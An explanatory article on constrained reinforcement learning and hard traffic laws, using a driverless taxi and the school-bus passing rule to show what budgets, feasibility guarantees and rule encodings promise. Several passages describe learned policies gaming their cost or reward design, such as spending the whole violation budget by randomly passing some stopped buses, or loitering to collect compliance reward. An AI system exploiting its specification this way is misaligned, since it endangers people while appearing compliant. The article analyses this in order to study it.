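# Constrained reinforcement learning and hard legal rules: what feasibility guarantees promise when conditions change

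## Reinforcement learning under constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Engineers apply it to games, robots and vehicles. A single score is a poor way to keep a vehicle within the law, because enough reward for speed can outweigh the penalty for a violation. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore keeps a separate tally of violations or other harm and sets a limit on it.

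Papers in the field call a system that respects the limit "feasible" or "safe". The mathematics usually supports a narrower claim than those words suggest to an outsider, who would take them as an assurance that the finished system will never break the rule.

### States, actions and rewards

A driverless taxi might make a decision ten times a second. The *state*, s, is everything the model records about the situation at one moment, including the taxi's position and speed, the road, and the other vehicles and their lights. An *action*, a, is something the taxi can do next, such as brake, hold its speed or change lane. A *policy*, π, is the learned rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. Each action leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. It also brings a *reward*, r, such as a point for every metre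 of progress towards the destination.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard name for this arrangement, a Markov decision process, and the standard aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways the traffic might unfold, each weighted by its probability. The total matters more than the next reward because consequences often arrive late, a point Bista (2026) makes repeatedly in *Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a taxi that speeds up now may have to brake hard at the next junction.

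The total reward over an endless future could be infinite. Researchers avoid this in two ways, and many papers use both. They can divide experience into *episodes*, bounded stretches after which the system restarts from a new initial state. For the taxi, an episode might be one trip from pick-up to drop-off. They can also apply a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ.

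Much of the learning takes place in a *simulator*, a program that computes the next state and the reward in place of the real world, because training can take a very large number of steps. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for constrained methods, trained each policy in its main comparison for 500 million steps. A real taxi making ten decisions a second would have to drive non-stop for about nineteen months to gather as many. But a simulator only approximates the streets, and engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap.

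### Adding a limit

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, attaches a second number to every step. Beside the reward there is now a *cost*, c, which counts or measures violations, and the designer sets a *budget*, d, for its total. The model goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Write R(π) for the expected total reward under policy π, and C(π) for the expected total cost:

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

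C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here E stands for the average over chance and Σₜ for the sum over time steps. The CMDP problem is to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Where there are several rules, each can have its own cost and its own budget.

A designer could skip the constraint, subtract a weighted cost from the reward and maximise the difference. Kushwaha and colleagues object that someone must then tune the weight, and that even a tuned weight does not guarantee that the constraint holds. The CRAX results fit this objection, since a baseline that subtracted costs from reward stayed within the cost limit on seven of eight tasks at the easiest level but on only two at the hardest. In a CMDP, the designer sets the limit and leaves the trade-off to the training procedure, which may, for instance, adjust the weight on the cost (a Lagrange multiplier) during training.

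### The taxi and the school bus

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop-arm, a small stop sign on its side. It is illegal in every state to pass the bus then. Drivers must wait until the lights stop flashing, the arm folds back and the bus moves off, according to *School Bus Safety*, a guidance page from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Human drivers often break the rule. *State Laws on School Bus Passing* (Wright, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey estimate of more than 43.5 million illegal passes in a single school year.

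In their comparison of 54 American jurisdictions, all 54 require a driver who comes up behind the stopped bus to stop, whatever the type of road. The duty varies for a driver who meets the bus from the front, and 40 of the 54 require no stop on a divided road. The example here therefore places the taxi behind the bus, where the rule is the same in every jurisdiction. Real driverless taxis face this rule too. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over it in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

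The rule can be written as a cost c that equals 1 at the step where the taxi passes a stopped bus with its red lights flashing and 0 at every other step, so each violation adds one unit. Benchmarks often use other cost functions. In some CRAX tasks, the cost accrues at every step for as long as the fault lasts. In others, it grows with the depth of the intrusion into a forbidden zone, so a slight intrusion adds less cost than a deep one. If the taxi's cost accrued for every tenth of a second spent alongside the bus, a policy could lower its cost by passing faster.

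Discounting also needs care. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a violation one minute into the trip has a weight of 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024. A policy that illegally passed one bus on every trip, always after the first minute, would then satisfy a budget of d = 0.01. Discounting may suit rewards, but under traffic law an offence is no smaller because it came later in the trip. For the bus rule it is better to set γ = 1 and add up the costs of a trip. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this undiscounted form, with episodes of limited length, and calls a policy feasible if its expected total cost is at most the threshold.

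With that choice, C(π) is the expected number of illegal passes per trip. A budget of d = 0.01 allows one pass per hundred trips on average. The taxi has no reason to do better, because reducing the cost below the budget has no value in the CMDP. If passing saves time, the optimal policy for the CMDP may use the whole budget by randomly passing a small share of stopped buses. Altman's theory explicitly allows for such policies. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that an optimal policy may have to choose among actions at random to meet its limits exactly.

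### Three claims about violations

Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's goal as maximising performance "while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment". This phrase covers at least three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

One claim is that the system commits **few violations while learning**. This matters a great deal if the taxi learns on real streets, but hardly at all if it learns in a simulator, where an illegal pass endangers nobody. The proven guarantees vary widely in strength. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every learning episode. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that training start from a cautious policy that already meets the constraint. The constraint also applies to expected cost, so a given trip may still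 contain a violation if the budget is above zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) allows violations during exploration and aims to limit their cumulative size. This limit grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, although the total may keep rising.

A different claim is that **the constraint holds at the end of training**. Benchmark tables usually report this. Tomilin and colleagues average the final policy's cost over 128 test episodes and call the policy safe if the result is below 25. That threshold is an adjustable benchmark setting that nobody proposes for road traffic, but it shows how much the technical meaning of "safe" can differ from the ordinary one. Under the same setting, a taxi that illegally passed 24 buses per trip would count as safe. The published scores also average over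 ten training runs with different random seeds, whereas an operator puts one policy on the road, and a single run can exceed the limit even when the average is below it.

A method that meets its constraint budget at the end of training may have exceeded it earlier. In one CRAX task, a simulated humanoid must walk forward without exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods through training on this task. All four met the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier, one by so much that its overshoot, averaged over all of training, was larger than the budget itself. A guarantee that covers every learning episode, like that of Wendl and colleagues, also covers the last one.

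The law requires **no violations in use**, meaning that the deployed taxi must not break the rules on any trip, on streets its designers did not choose in advance. With any budget above zero, neither of the other claims guarantees this, because both concern averages. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) points out for simulated driving that a policy can satisfy its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. Even a perfect record in training would show compliance only under the training conditions.

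### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions under which a policy was trained or tested and those under which it is used. C(π) depends on these conditions as well as on the policy, though the notation shows only the policy. The average in C(π) is taken over one particular environment, with its own starting states and traffic.

Suppose the taxi's policy wrongly passes one stopped bus in ten, and that in training the taxi met one stopped bus per hundred trips. The expected cost is 0.001 per trip, a tenth of the budget of 0.01. The operator then moves the taxi to a district with many schools at the start of the school day, where it meets two stopped buses per trip. The expected cost rises to 0.2 per trip, twenty times the budget, even though the policy handles each bus as it did before.

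*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces shifts to five parts of the interaction between agent and environment. The starting states can change, as when trips begin outside schools instead of at an airport. The observations can change, as when low sun washes out the red lights in the camera image. The policy as implemented can differ from the one that training optimised, for example if the car's computer runs a compressed copy. The dynamics, which determine how one state leads to the next, can change, as when a wet road lengthens the braking distance. Finally, the reward mechanism can change, for example if the operator starts rewarding punctuality.

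In a CMDP, the cost function can change as well as the reward. If a legislature extends the bus rule to a new kind of vehicle, the old cost function still counts only violations of the old rule, so a policy can stay within its budget while breaking the new law. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the assumption that constraints remain valid after deployment as a key limitation of existing approaches. Conditions may change once, between training and use, or keep changing while the system runs, which researchers call non-stationarity.

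A policy that satisfies a constraint in training can violate it when conditions change. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight constrained algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. They then tested the policies on patients outside the training group, whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food. Policies that had satisfied their constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on the new patients, across types of diabetes, age groups and families of algorithm. A shield, which checks proposed actions before they take effect, recovered much of the lost safety.

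The patients were simulated and the requirements were clinical, so we can't infer the size of the effect for taxis. But the same logical gap exists for a taxi operator who shows that C(π) ≤ d in a simulator. That result applies only to the simulator. The operator needs another argument to show that the bound holds on the street, and yet another to show that there will be no violations at all, rather than a low average. To assess a theorem or test offered as proof of safety, we therefore need to know which of these three claims it supports, and under what conditions.

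## What a hard legal rule demands

The cost function for the bus rule fits on one line, but whoever writes it has to decide what counts as passing and when the duty to wait begins and ends. The taxi or the simulator then has to detect when the duty applies. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, splits this work into three steps. *Encoding* puts the law into a form that a machine can process. *Determination* establishes whether past or planned conduct breaks the encoded rule. *Constrained learning* then trains the policy to comply with the rule.

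Each step depends on the one before, so an error in one carries into the next. If the encoding omits part of the rule, a training method can meet its constraint exactly and still produce a taxi that breaks the law. The guarantees of constrained reinforcement learning apply only to the last step. They hold for whatever cost function is given, whether or not it matches the statute.

### From forbidden states to intent

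Ashton, a computer scientist, sorts laws by what a learning system needs to obey them, but warns that the scheme lacks a lawyer's input. The simplest laws forbid a state, such as driving above 30 miles per hour in a town or flying a drone near an airport. A system can usually detect a breach from the present state alone, so a cost per step represents these laws well. Most research on safe reinforcement learning has dealt with laws of this kind. Context can still matter. A solid centre line generally forbids overtaking, but overtaking may be lawful when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane.

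Other laws forbid causing a particular state. Britain's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, but markets can also become disorderly without the algorithm's involvement. A cost for every disorderly minute would therefore penalise the algorithm for the conduct of others. To avoid this, the system needs a causal model that can estimate what would have happened had it acted differently. Physical safety seldom requires such a model, because a drone operator wants to keep the drone away from a volcano whether the drone flew there or the wind blew it.

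Some offences consist of a course of conduct. Careless driving is an offence in Britain even if it leaves no lasting change in the world. A single frame of video may not reveal it, so the system needs a memory of what it has done. Causing death by careless driving requires both the conduct and a forbidden result, so the system may also have to reason about causation.

Lawyers call an offence *inchoate* when the harm it concerns need not happen, as with attempted murder or possession of drugs with intent to supply. To avoid these offences, a system must predict where its current behaviour is likely to lead. Anyone judging whether it has committed one needs to know its policy, because its history alone does not show what it would have done next.

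Rules that depend on intent are the hardest case. American law against "spoofing" forbids traders from placing orders they intend to cancel. Honest traders cancel orders too, so identical trading records can reflect either lawful or criminal conduct. Ashton starts from the idea that an agent directly intends an outcome if its action foreseeably causes the outcome and the agent desires it. Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the value of each state, which gives some evidence of what they "desire". Recklessness and negligence depend more on what was foreseeable. A system trained without a model of its environment makes no explicit forecasts, so a court could only ask what an outside observer would have foreseen. Ashton considers it an open problem to define intent in a way that would satisfy both a court and a programmer.

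### The bus rule as a formula

The bus rule needs no test of intent, but it does need memory. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, makes this visible. Take three propositions, each true or false at every step:

- b: a school bus ahead has stopped and its red lights are flashing
- p: the taxi passes that bus
- e: the lights are off, the stop-arm is in and the bus is moving

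A first attempt at the rule is □(b → ¬p). The box means "always", the arrow "if … then" and the hooked dash "not", so the taxi must never pass while the lights flash. This is too weak. Drivers must wait until the bus moves off, and for a few seconds beforehand the lights are already dark. A better version is

□( b → (e R ¬p) )

The letter R stands for "release". Once b is true, the taxi must not pass up to and including the step at which e becomes true. If e never becomes true, it must not pass at all. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, call this a maintenance obligation, a duty to keep something up from a trigger until a deadline. Negating the formula gives the condition for a violation:

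♢( b ∧ (¬e U p) )

At some point (♢) the bus is flashing and (∧) the release does not come until (U) the taxi has already passed.

A taxi that observes only a stationary bus with dark lights can't tell whether the duty applies, because the bus may have parked an hour ago or its lights may have gone out a second ago. Neufeld and colleagues solve this by converting the formula into an automaton, which here needs only three conditions: no duty, waiting and violated. They add the automaton's current condition to the state that the policy observes. This gives the policy the history it needs and makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again.

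They also describe achievement obligations, which require something to happen at least once before a deadline, such as "stop before you reach the bus." A taxi that stops, waits a second and then drives past the bus has met that obligation but broken the duty to stay behind the bus. This distinction matters in the federal recall query into Waymo, which concerns a defect that could make its cars pass school buses after initially slowing or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the software fix.

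Even the better formula leaves many cases unresolved. It has no exception for a police officer who waves the taxi past, and someone must anticipate each exception and write a separate proposition for it. Its terms are also vague. A bus that creeps forward at walking pace may or may not have "stopped", and a taxi that draws level with the rear wheels may or may not have "passed". If the lights come on when the taxi is five metres behind at full speed, the taxi cannot avoid violating the formula, though a court might excuse the driver.

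The propositions are also only labels that software attaches to sensor data. Ashton assumes a reliable mapping from what the learner perceives to the terms of the law, but adds that nobody can take one for granted. If low sun hides the red lights, the software sets b to false. The formula then holds, so the software records no violation when the taxi breaks the law.

### Exceptions, broken duties and conflicts

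Many traffic rules modify other rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example that a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply this rule, a machine needs a definition of proceeding that includes turning right, since otherwise the permission has nothing to override. It also needs a definition of unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object. A designer can translate all this into temporal logic by hand, but may make mistakes, and Neufeld considers temporal logic better suited to simple safety constraints than to legal norms. It can describe the conditions under which someone breaks a duty but cannot express the duty itself.

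Turning a formula into a training signal brings another difficulty. A conditional rule also holds whenever its trigger is absent, so a system rewarded for compliance earns the reward even when it does nothing relevant. Neufeld and colleagues analyse a small game in which a merchant earns 50 points for each resource gathered and 100 for each one delivered to market, and must not cut wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for each compliant step has to exceed about 103 points to outweigh the gain from wood. It also has to stay below about 60, or the merchant does better by loitering in a danger zone to collect it for longer. No reward meets both conditions, so they penalise violations and give no reward for compliance, which is also how the cost in a CMDP works.

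A *contrary-to-duty obligation* applies only once somebody has broken another duty. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) presents the standard puzzle, which comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. These four statements are compatible, yet the standard logic of obligation derives a contradiction from them. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) attributes the problem to how this logic defines an obligation, as whatever holds in every ideal world. Nobody has broken a duty in an ideal world, so the logic cannot distinguish better from worse ways to act after a breach.

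Suppose the law required any driver who had begun to pass a school bus illegally to stop at once. If a designer joined this duty and the ban on passing into one formula, the added duty would have no effect, because a taxi that never passes already satisfies it and a taxi that has begun to pass has made the whole formula false, whatever it does next. Neufeld and colleagues instead give each duty its own penalty. In their game, a merchant loses 5 points for entering a danger zone and 120 points for failing to surrender its goods if bandits attack there. When the experimenters forced the merchant through one danger zone, it surrendered its goods, then avoided the next zone, where it had a choice.

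An ordinary test drive may never reach the situations in which such duties apply. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes starting from the states that follow a breach of the main duty and verifying that the policy meets the secondary duty from there.

Rules can also conflict. If an ambulance comes up behind the taxi while a school bus is unloading ahead, the taxi may be unable to clear the way without passing the bus. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a method for such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules ranked by priority, each with a measure of how badly an outcome violates it. The designer need not rank every pair of rules. When the ranking is complete, the method compares two possible trips on the highest rule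 first, and a lower rule matters only if the trips tie on every rule above it. If the school bus rule ranks above punctuality, arriving on time cannot compensate for passing the bus.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan bring this kind of ranking into reinforcement learning in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by computing the penalties that make a learner follow a given order of norms. In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset, and every route there crossed a danger zone. With only the ban on danger zones in force, it circled near its home until time ran out. When the duty to reach the market ranked above the ban, it crossed the unavoidable zone but avoided a second one on a more profitable route. Computing the penalties took about two and a half hours for this small grid, and the method does not yet extend to the neural networks that complex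 driving would need.

Their theorem shows that an optimal policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations, starting with the highest-ranked norm, though that minimum may not be zero. "Hard" can therefore mean either that the system never breaks the rule, which may be impossible when rules conflict, or that it never trades a violation for reward, which a ranking can ensure. A CMDP with a budget above zero does not guarantee either property.

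Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires an autonomous vehicle to end its journey in a minimal-risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. But stopping can cause other problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have vehicles moved.

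### Rules and standards

The bus rule is a bright-line rule, which means it names the forbidden act and most cases are easy to decide. Much of driving law instead uses standards, such as reasonable care, which leave the decision to a later judgement about the whole situation. A designer can replace a standard with a bright line, as with the one-metre test for safety, but the result is a different rule. The test forbids passing a parked car at 90 centimetres, even though that may be careful, and allows passing a child at 110 centimetres, which may not be.

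Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on both. Its safety principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten of these principles in draft. The first is to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. Others require the vehicle to behave predictably and adapt to road and weather conditions, which no short list of propositions would capture. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

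The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because too few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. It proposes testing observable behaviours instead. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar approach to automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An assessor could use that definition, but a learning algorithm would still need examples of the assessor's verdicts, or a model of them, in place of a formula.

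### One violation or a rate

Speeding and many other traffic offences are strict liability offences, meaning the prosecution does not have to prove that the driver meant to break the law or drove carelessly. Strict liability suits machines well because nobody has to establish what the machine intended. It also makes good average conduct no defence, so a driver who has waited behind a thousand stopped school buses still commits an offence by driving past the next one. Careless driving is different, because the court has to find fault in the manner of driving.

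California also counts individual violations by driverless cars, but attaches lighter consequences to each one. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an alleged traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a risk of injury. The California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended licence. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the official count depends on the companies' reporting.

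Heavier sanctions depend on the pattern of violations. The DMV has said that repeated or severe noncompliance may lead to step-by-step enforcement, up to the loss of the permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The regulations adopted in April 2026 also allow the DMV to reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones after three of the company's cars had entered one closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents near that site had caused no injuries or collisions.

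To be approved under the British Act, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a driver, and section 1 treats it as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The government must also report every year on how the whole fleet performs. Both requirements concern rates, so a bound on expected cost is relevant evidence if it holds on real roads.

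A budget above zero can thus represent a regulator's tolerance but not the bus rule. Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California as of September 2025, according to the California State Assembly. At that volume, a fleet that exactly met the budget of one illegal pass per hundred trips would illegally pass school buses more than 10,000 times a month, and each pass would be a separate violation.

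## Limits on averages and limits on every case

A CMDP limits an average, but researchers also write constraints on the probability of a violation, on the worst episodes and on individual steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common forms. A policy can satisfy one of them and badly fail another, so the claim that a system "meets its safety constraint" means little unless the formula is given.

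### Six constraints for one rule

Let K be the number of school buses that the taxi passes illegally on one trip. K varies with the traffic and any randomness in the policy. If each violation has a cost of one and there is no discounting, K is also the total cost of the trip, so C(π) = E[K]. The table lists six limits that a designer could set.

| Limit on | Formula | Meaning for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
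| Expected cost | E[K] ≤ d | At most d illegal passes per trip on average |
| Probability of a violation | P(K ≥ 1) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of trips contain an illegal pass |
| Worst tail | CVaR_β(K) ≤ d | At most d illegal passes on average over the worst share β of trips |
| Each context | E_z[K] ≤ d for every z | The average stays within d in every district z |
| Each step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w for every t | No single step costs more than w |
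| Total cost, almost surely | P(K ≤ d) = 1 | Trips with more than d illegal passes have probability zero |

The tail limit uses *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, a measure from finance:

CVaR_β(K) = min over ν of ( ν + E[max(K − ν, 0)] / β )

The best ν is the threshold that separates the worst fraction β of trips from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which those worst trips exceed it. Suppose the taxi illegally passes one bus on 1% of trips and none on the others. It averages 0.01 illegal passes per trip, but its CVaR is 0.1 over the worst tenth of trips and 1 over the worst hundredth.

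Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, study a limit w on the cost of every step. This is equivalent to requiring M ≤ w, where M is the highest cost of any step in the episode. They consider it impractical to enforce this strictly in a random environment that the learner cannot model, so they require E[M] + k·Var[M] ≤ w instead. This keeps M below w with high probability, and a larger k gives more confidence.

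Other papers limit only the *expected* cost of each step, and even a small limit can allow a large total. Over a twenty-minute trip with 12,000 decisions, a limit of 0.01 per decision allows an expected total cost of up to 120.

In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability one". Since K is a whole number, an almost-sure budget of 0.01 allows no illegal passes, whereas a budget of 0.01 for the average allows one per hundred trips.

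### How the limits relate

A limit on the average also caps the probability of a violation. K is at least 1 on every trip with a violation and 0 on every other trip, so

P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K] ≤ d.

A low probability of violation does not guarantee a low average number of violations. A policy that made 50 illegal passes on one trip in a hundred, and none on the others, would have a violation probability of 0.01 per trip but would average 0.5 illegal passes per trip.

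The cap applies to a single trip. If each trip has a 0.01 chance of a violation and the trips are independent, the probability of at least one violation in a thousand trips is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is above 0.9999. An operator who wanted less than a 1% chance of any violation in a million trips, roughly a month of Waymo's trips in California, would need to cap the chance of a violation at about one in a hundred million per trip.

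Discounting weakens the cap further, because a late violation adds so little to the discounted cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much of the guarantee survives if the designer scales the discounted budget to aim for a violation probability of at most δ over steps 0 to T. The constraint then guarantees only κδ, where

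κ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ).

Without discounting, κ is 1. With γ = 0.99 and T = 500, it is about 30, so an intended cap of 1% becomes a cap of 30%.

Mestres and colleagues nevertheless used a discounted cost to train a walking robot and a drone, because it worked better in practice. When they constrained the probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. According to Wachi and colleagues, expected cost is also popular because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so methods developed for one work for the other.

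A limit on each context is stricter than a limit on the overall average. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, illustrate the difference with two equally likely contexts, A and B, and three options:

- a risky plan, which earns 1.0 and violates a limit 60% of the time
- a cautious plan, which earns 0.8 and violates a limit never in A but 10% of the time in B
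- deferring the decision, which earns 0.3 and never violates a limit

If the violation rate may average 5% over both contexts, the best policy always chooses the cautious plan and earns 0.8. All its violations occur in B, where the rate is 10%, twice the limit. If the 5% limit must hold in each context, the policy can choose the cautious plan only half the time in B, and it earns 0.675 overall. If every plan the policy might choose must meet the limit, it has to defer in B and earns 0.55.

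The stricter limits reduce reward, but they still hold if the frequency of each context changes. If the rate is at most 5% in A and at most 5% in B, it is at most 5% in any mixture of the two. The policy that meets only the overall average would violate a limit 10% of the time if B became the only context. A taxi operator could likewise set a separate limit for districts with many schools, to protect against a move to such a district. But someone has to list the contexts in advance, and the limits do not cover a context missing from the list.

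### Why not set the budget to zero?

If the law allows no violations, d can be set to zero. Because K is never negative, its average can be zero only if K is zero with probability one, so the limits on the average, the probability, the tail and the total all coincide. A zero budget therefore expresses the hard rule, but only for trips drawn from the training distribution, because situations that never occur in training add nothing to the average.

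A zero budget (d = 0) also violates *Slater's condition*, which many convergence proofs assume. The condition requires at least one policy with an expected cost strictly below the budget, but no policy can make fewer than zero illegal passes.

The proofs use this room to allow for errors. A learner can only estimate its costs, so it aims for a limit slightly stricter than the real one. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) takes this approach and assumes that the room is positive. So does *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), which needs a stronger form of Slater's condition. The "zero constraint violation" in its title means that expected cost does not exceed the budget, so if the budget is above zero, the policy may still pass school buses illegally.

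The proof by Mestres and colleagues that their training method converges also requires a strict margin. With a zero budget, this margin disappears at exactly the policies that never violate the rule. The expected cost of these policies is already at its minimum, so its gradient, which the method uses to reduce the cost, is zero.

Without Slater's condition, a learner may have only a weaker guarantee. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022), which studies learning from data that another policy collected, constructs a problem where the condition fails and no method can ensure zero constraint violation. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) makes the total violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds, assuming only that some policy meets the constraint. To meet the constraint in every round, it also assumes Slater's condition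 and prior knowledge of a policy that meets the constraint with room to spare.

A designer can still train with a zero budget, and the resulting policy may comply perfectly, but these theorems do not guarantee that it will, and test drives cannot confirm it. A policy that violates the rule on one trip in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test trips without a violation. A record without violations can support an upper bound on the violation rate, which more violation-free trips would lower but never bring to zero.

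The taxi may also be able to meet the constraint only by staying in the depot. If the bus's lights sometimes come on too late for the taxi to stop, even rarely, a zero budget rules out every policy that drives at full speed near a bus.

### Same average, different episodes

Two policies can do the same damage on average but differ greatly in their worst cases. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can repeatedly go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Under an almost-sure limit of 5 units of damage, the optimal policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns the same average reward, but about a third of its episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and 2.6% reach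 20 or more.

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) looked for the same effect in Craftax, a survival game. They set three rules, each of which an agent could break for a higher score. In their main test, the agent must not kill harmless creatures, which are easy food. An agent trained without the rule killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes.

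They compared four ways to train an agent to follow the rules:

- penalties, which in some versions also end the episode
- a range of fixed weights on violations
- a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight to meet an average budget
- a per-episode objective, which scores each episode before averaging

Under the per-episode objective, an episode's game score counts almost in full if its violations stay within a set tolerance and hardly at all if they exceed it. Having few violations in one episode therefore cannot offset having too many in another.

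Each training run lasted a billion steps, and the team repeated it with three random seeds. They then tested each setting on about 2,400 episodes and counted every violation. On a plot of average score against average violations, all four methods followed the same curve. Theory predicts this, because some fixed weighting can reach any point on that curve. The episode counts did differ between three agents with similar scores:

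| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode objective, tolerance of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fixed-weight agent also killed more creatures on average, which explains part of its longer tail. The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is cleaner, and the gap is small. The gap was wider under a rule against cutting too much wood, where the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode objective and 3.73 with the Lagrangian agent. But Singh and colleagues call that a weaker test, and one of the training runs collapsed.

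The per-episode agent still killed a creature in about half of its episodes, which its tolerance of one allowed. With a tolerance of zero, it killed almost none and scored about 31, but the other methods did about as well at their strictest settings. This fits the inequality P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K], since few episodes can include a kill when the average number of kills is close to zero. The choice of objective therefore matters most when the budget is well above zero. Singh and colleagues add that an average is the right target when violations offset one another, as with a power or bandwidth budget.

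An earlier method puts the limit on each episode into the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, let the policy observe z, the budget left in the current episode. It starts at d and changes at each step by

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ,

where cₜ is the cost of the step. Once z falls below zero, the learner pays a large penalty at every step. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy that avoids it keeps every episode within the budget almost surely. In practice the penalty is finite, so the method only approximates this guarantee.

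On a robot-arm task with a budget of 10, Sootla and colleagues compared their method, Sauté RL, with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 method that limits expected cost. In the training data, CPO's average cost was 9.95, just within the budget, but one episode in ten cost 11.69 or more, and one in a hundred cost 13.18 or more. Sauté RL's average cost was 4.51, with one episode in ten costing 8.78 or more and one in a hundred costing 9.12 or more.

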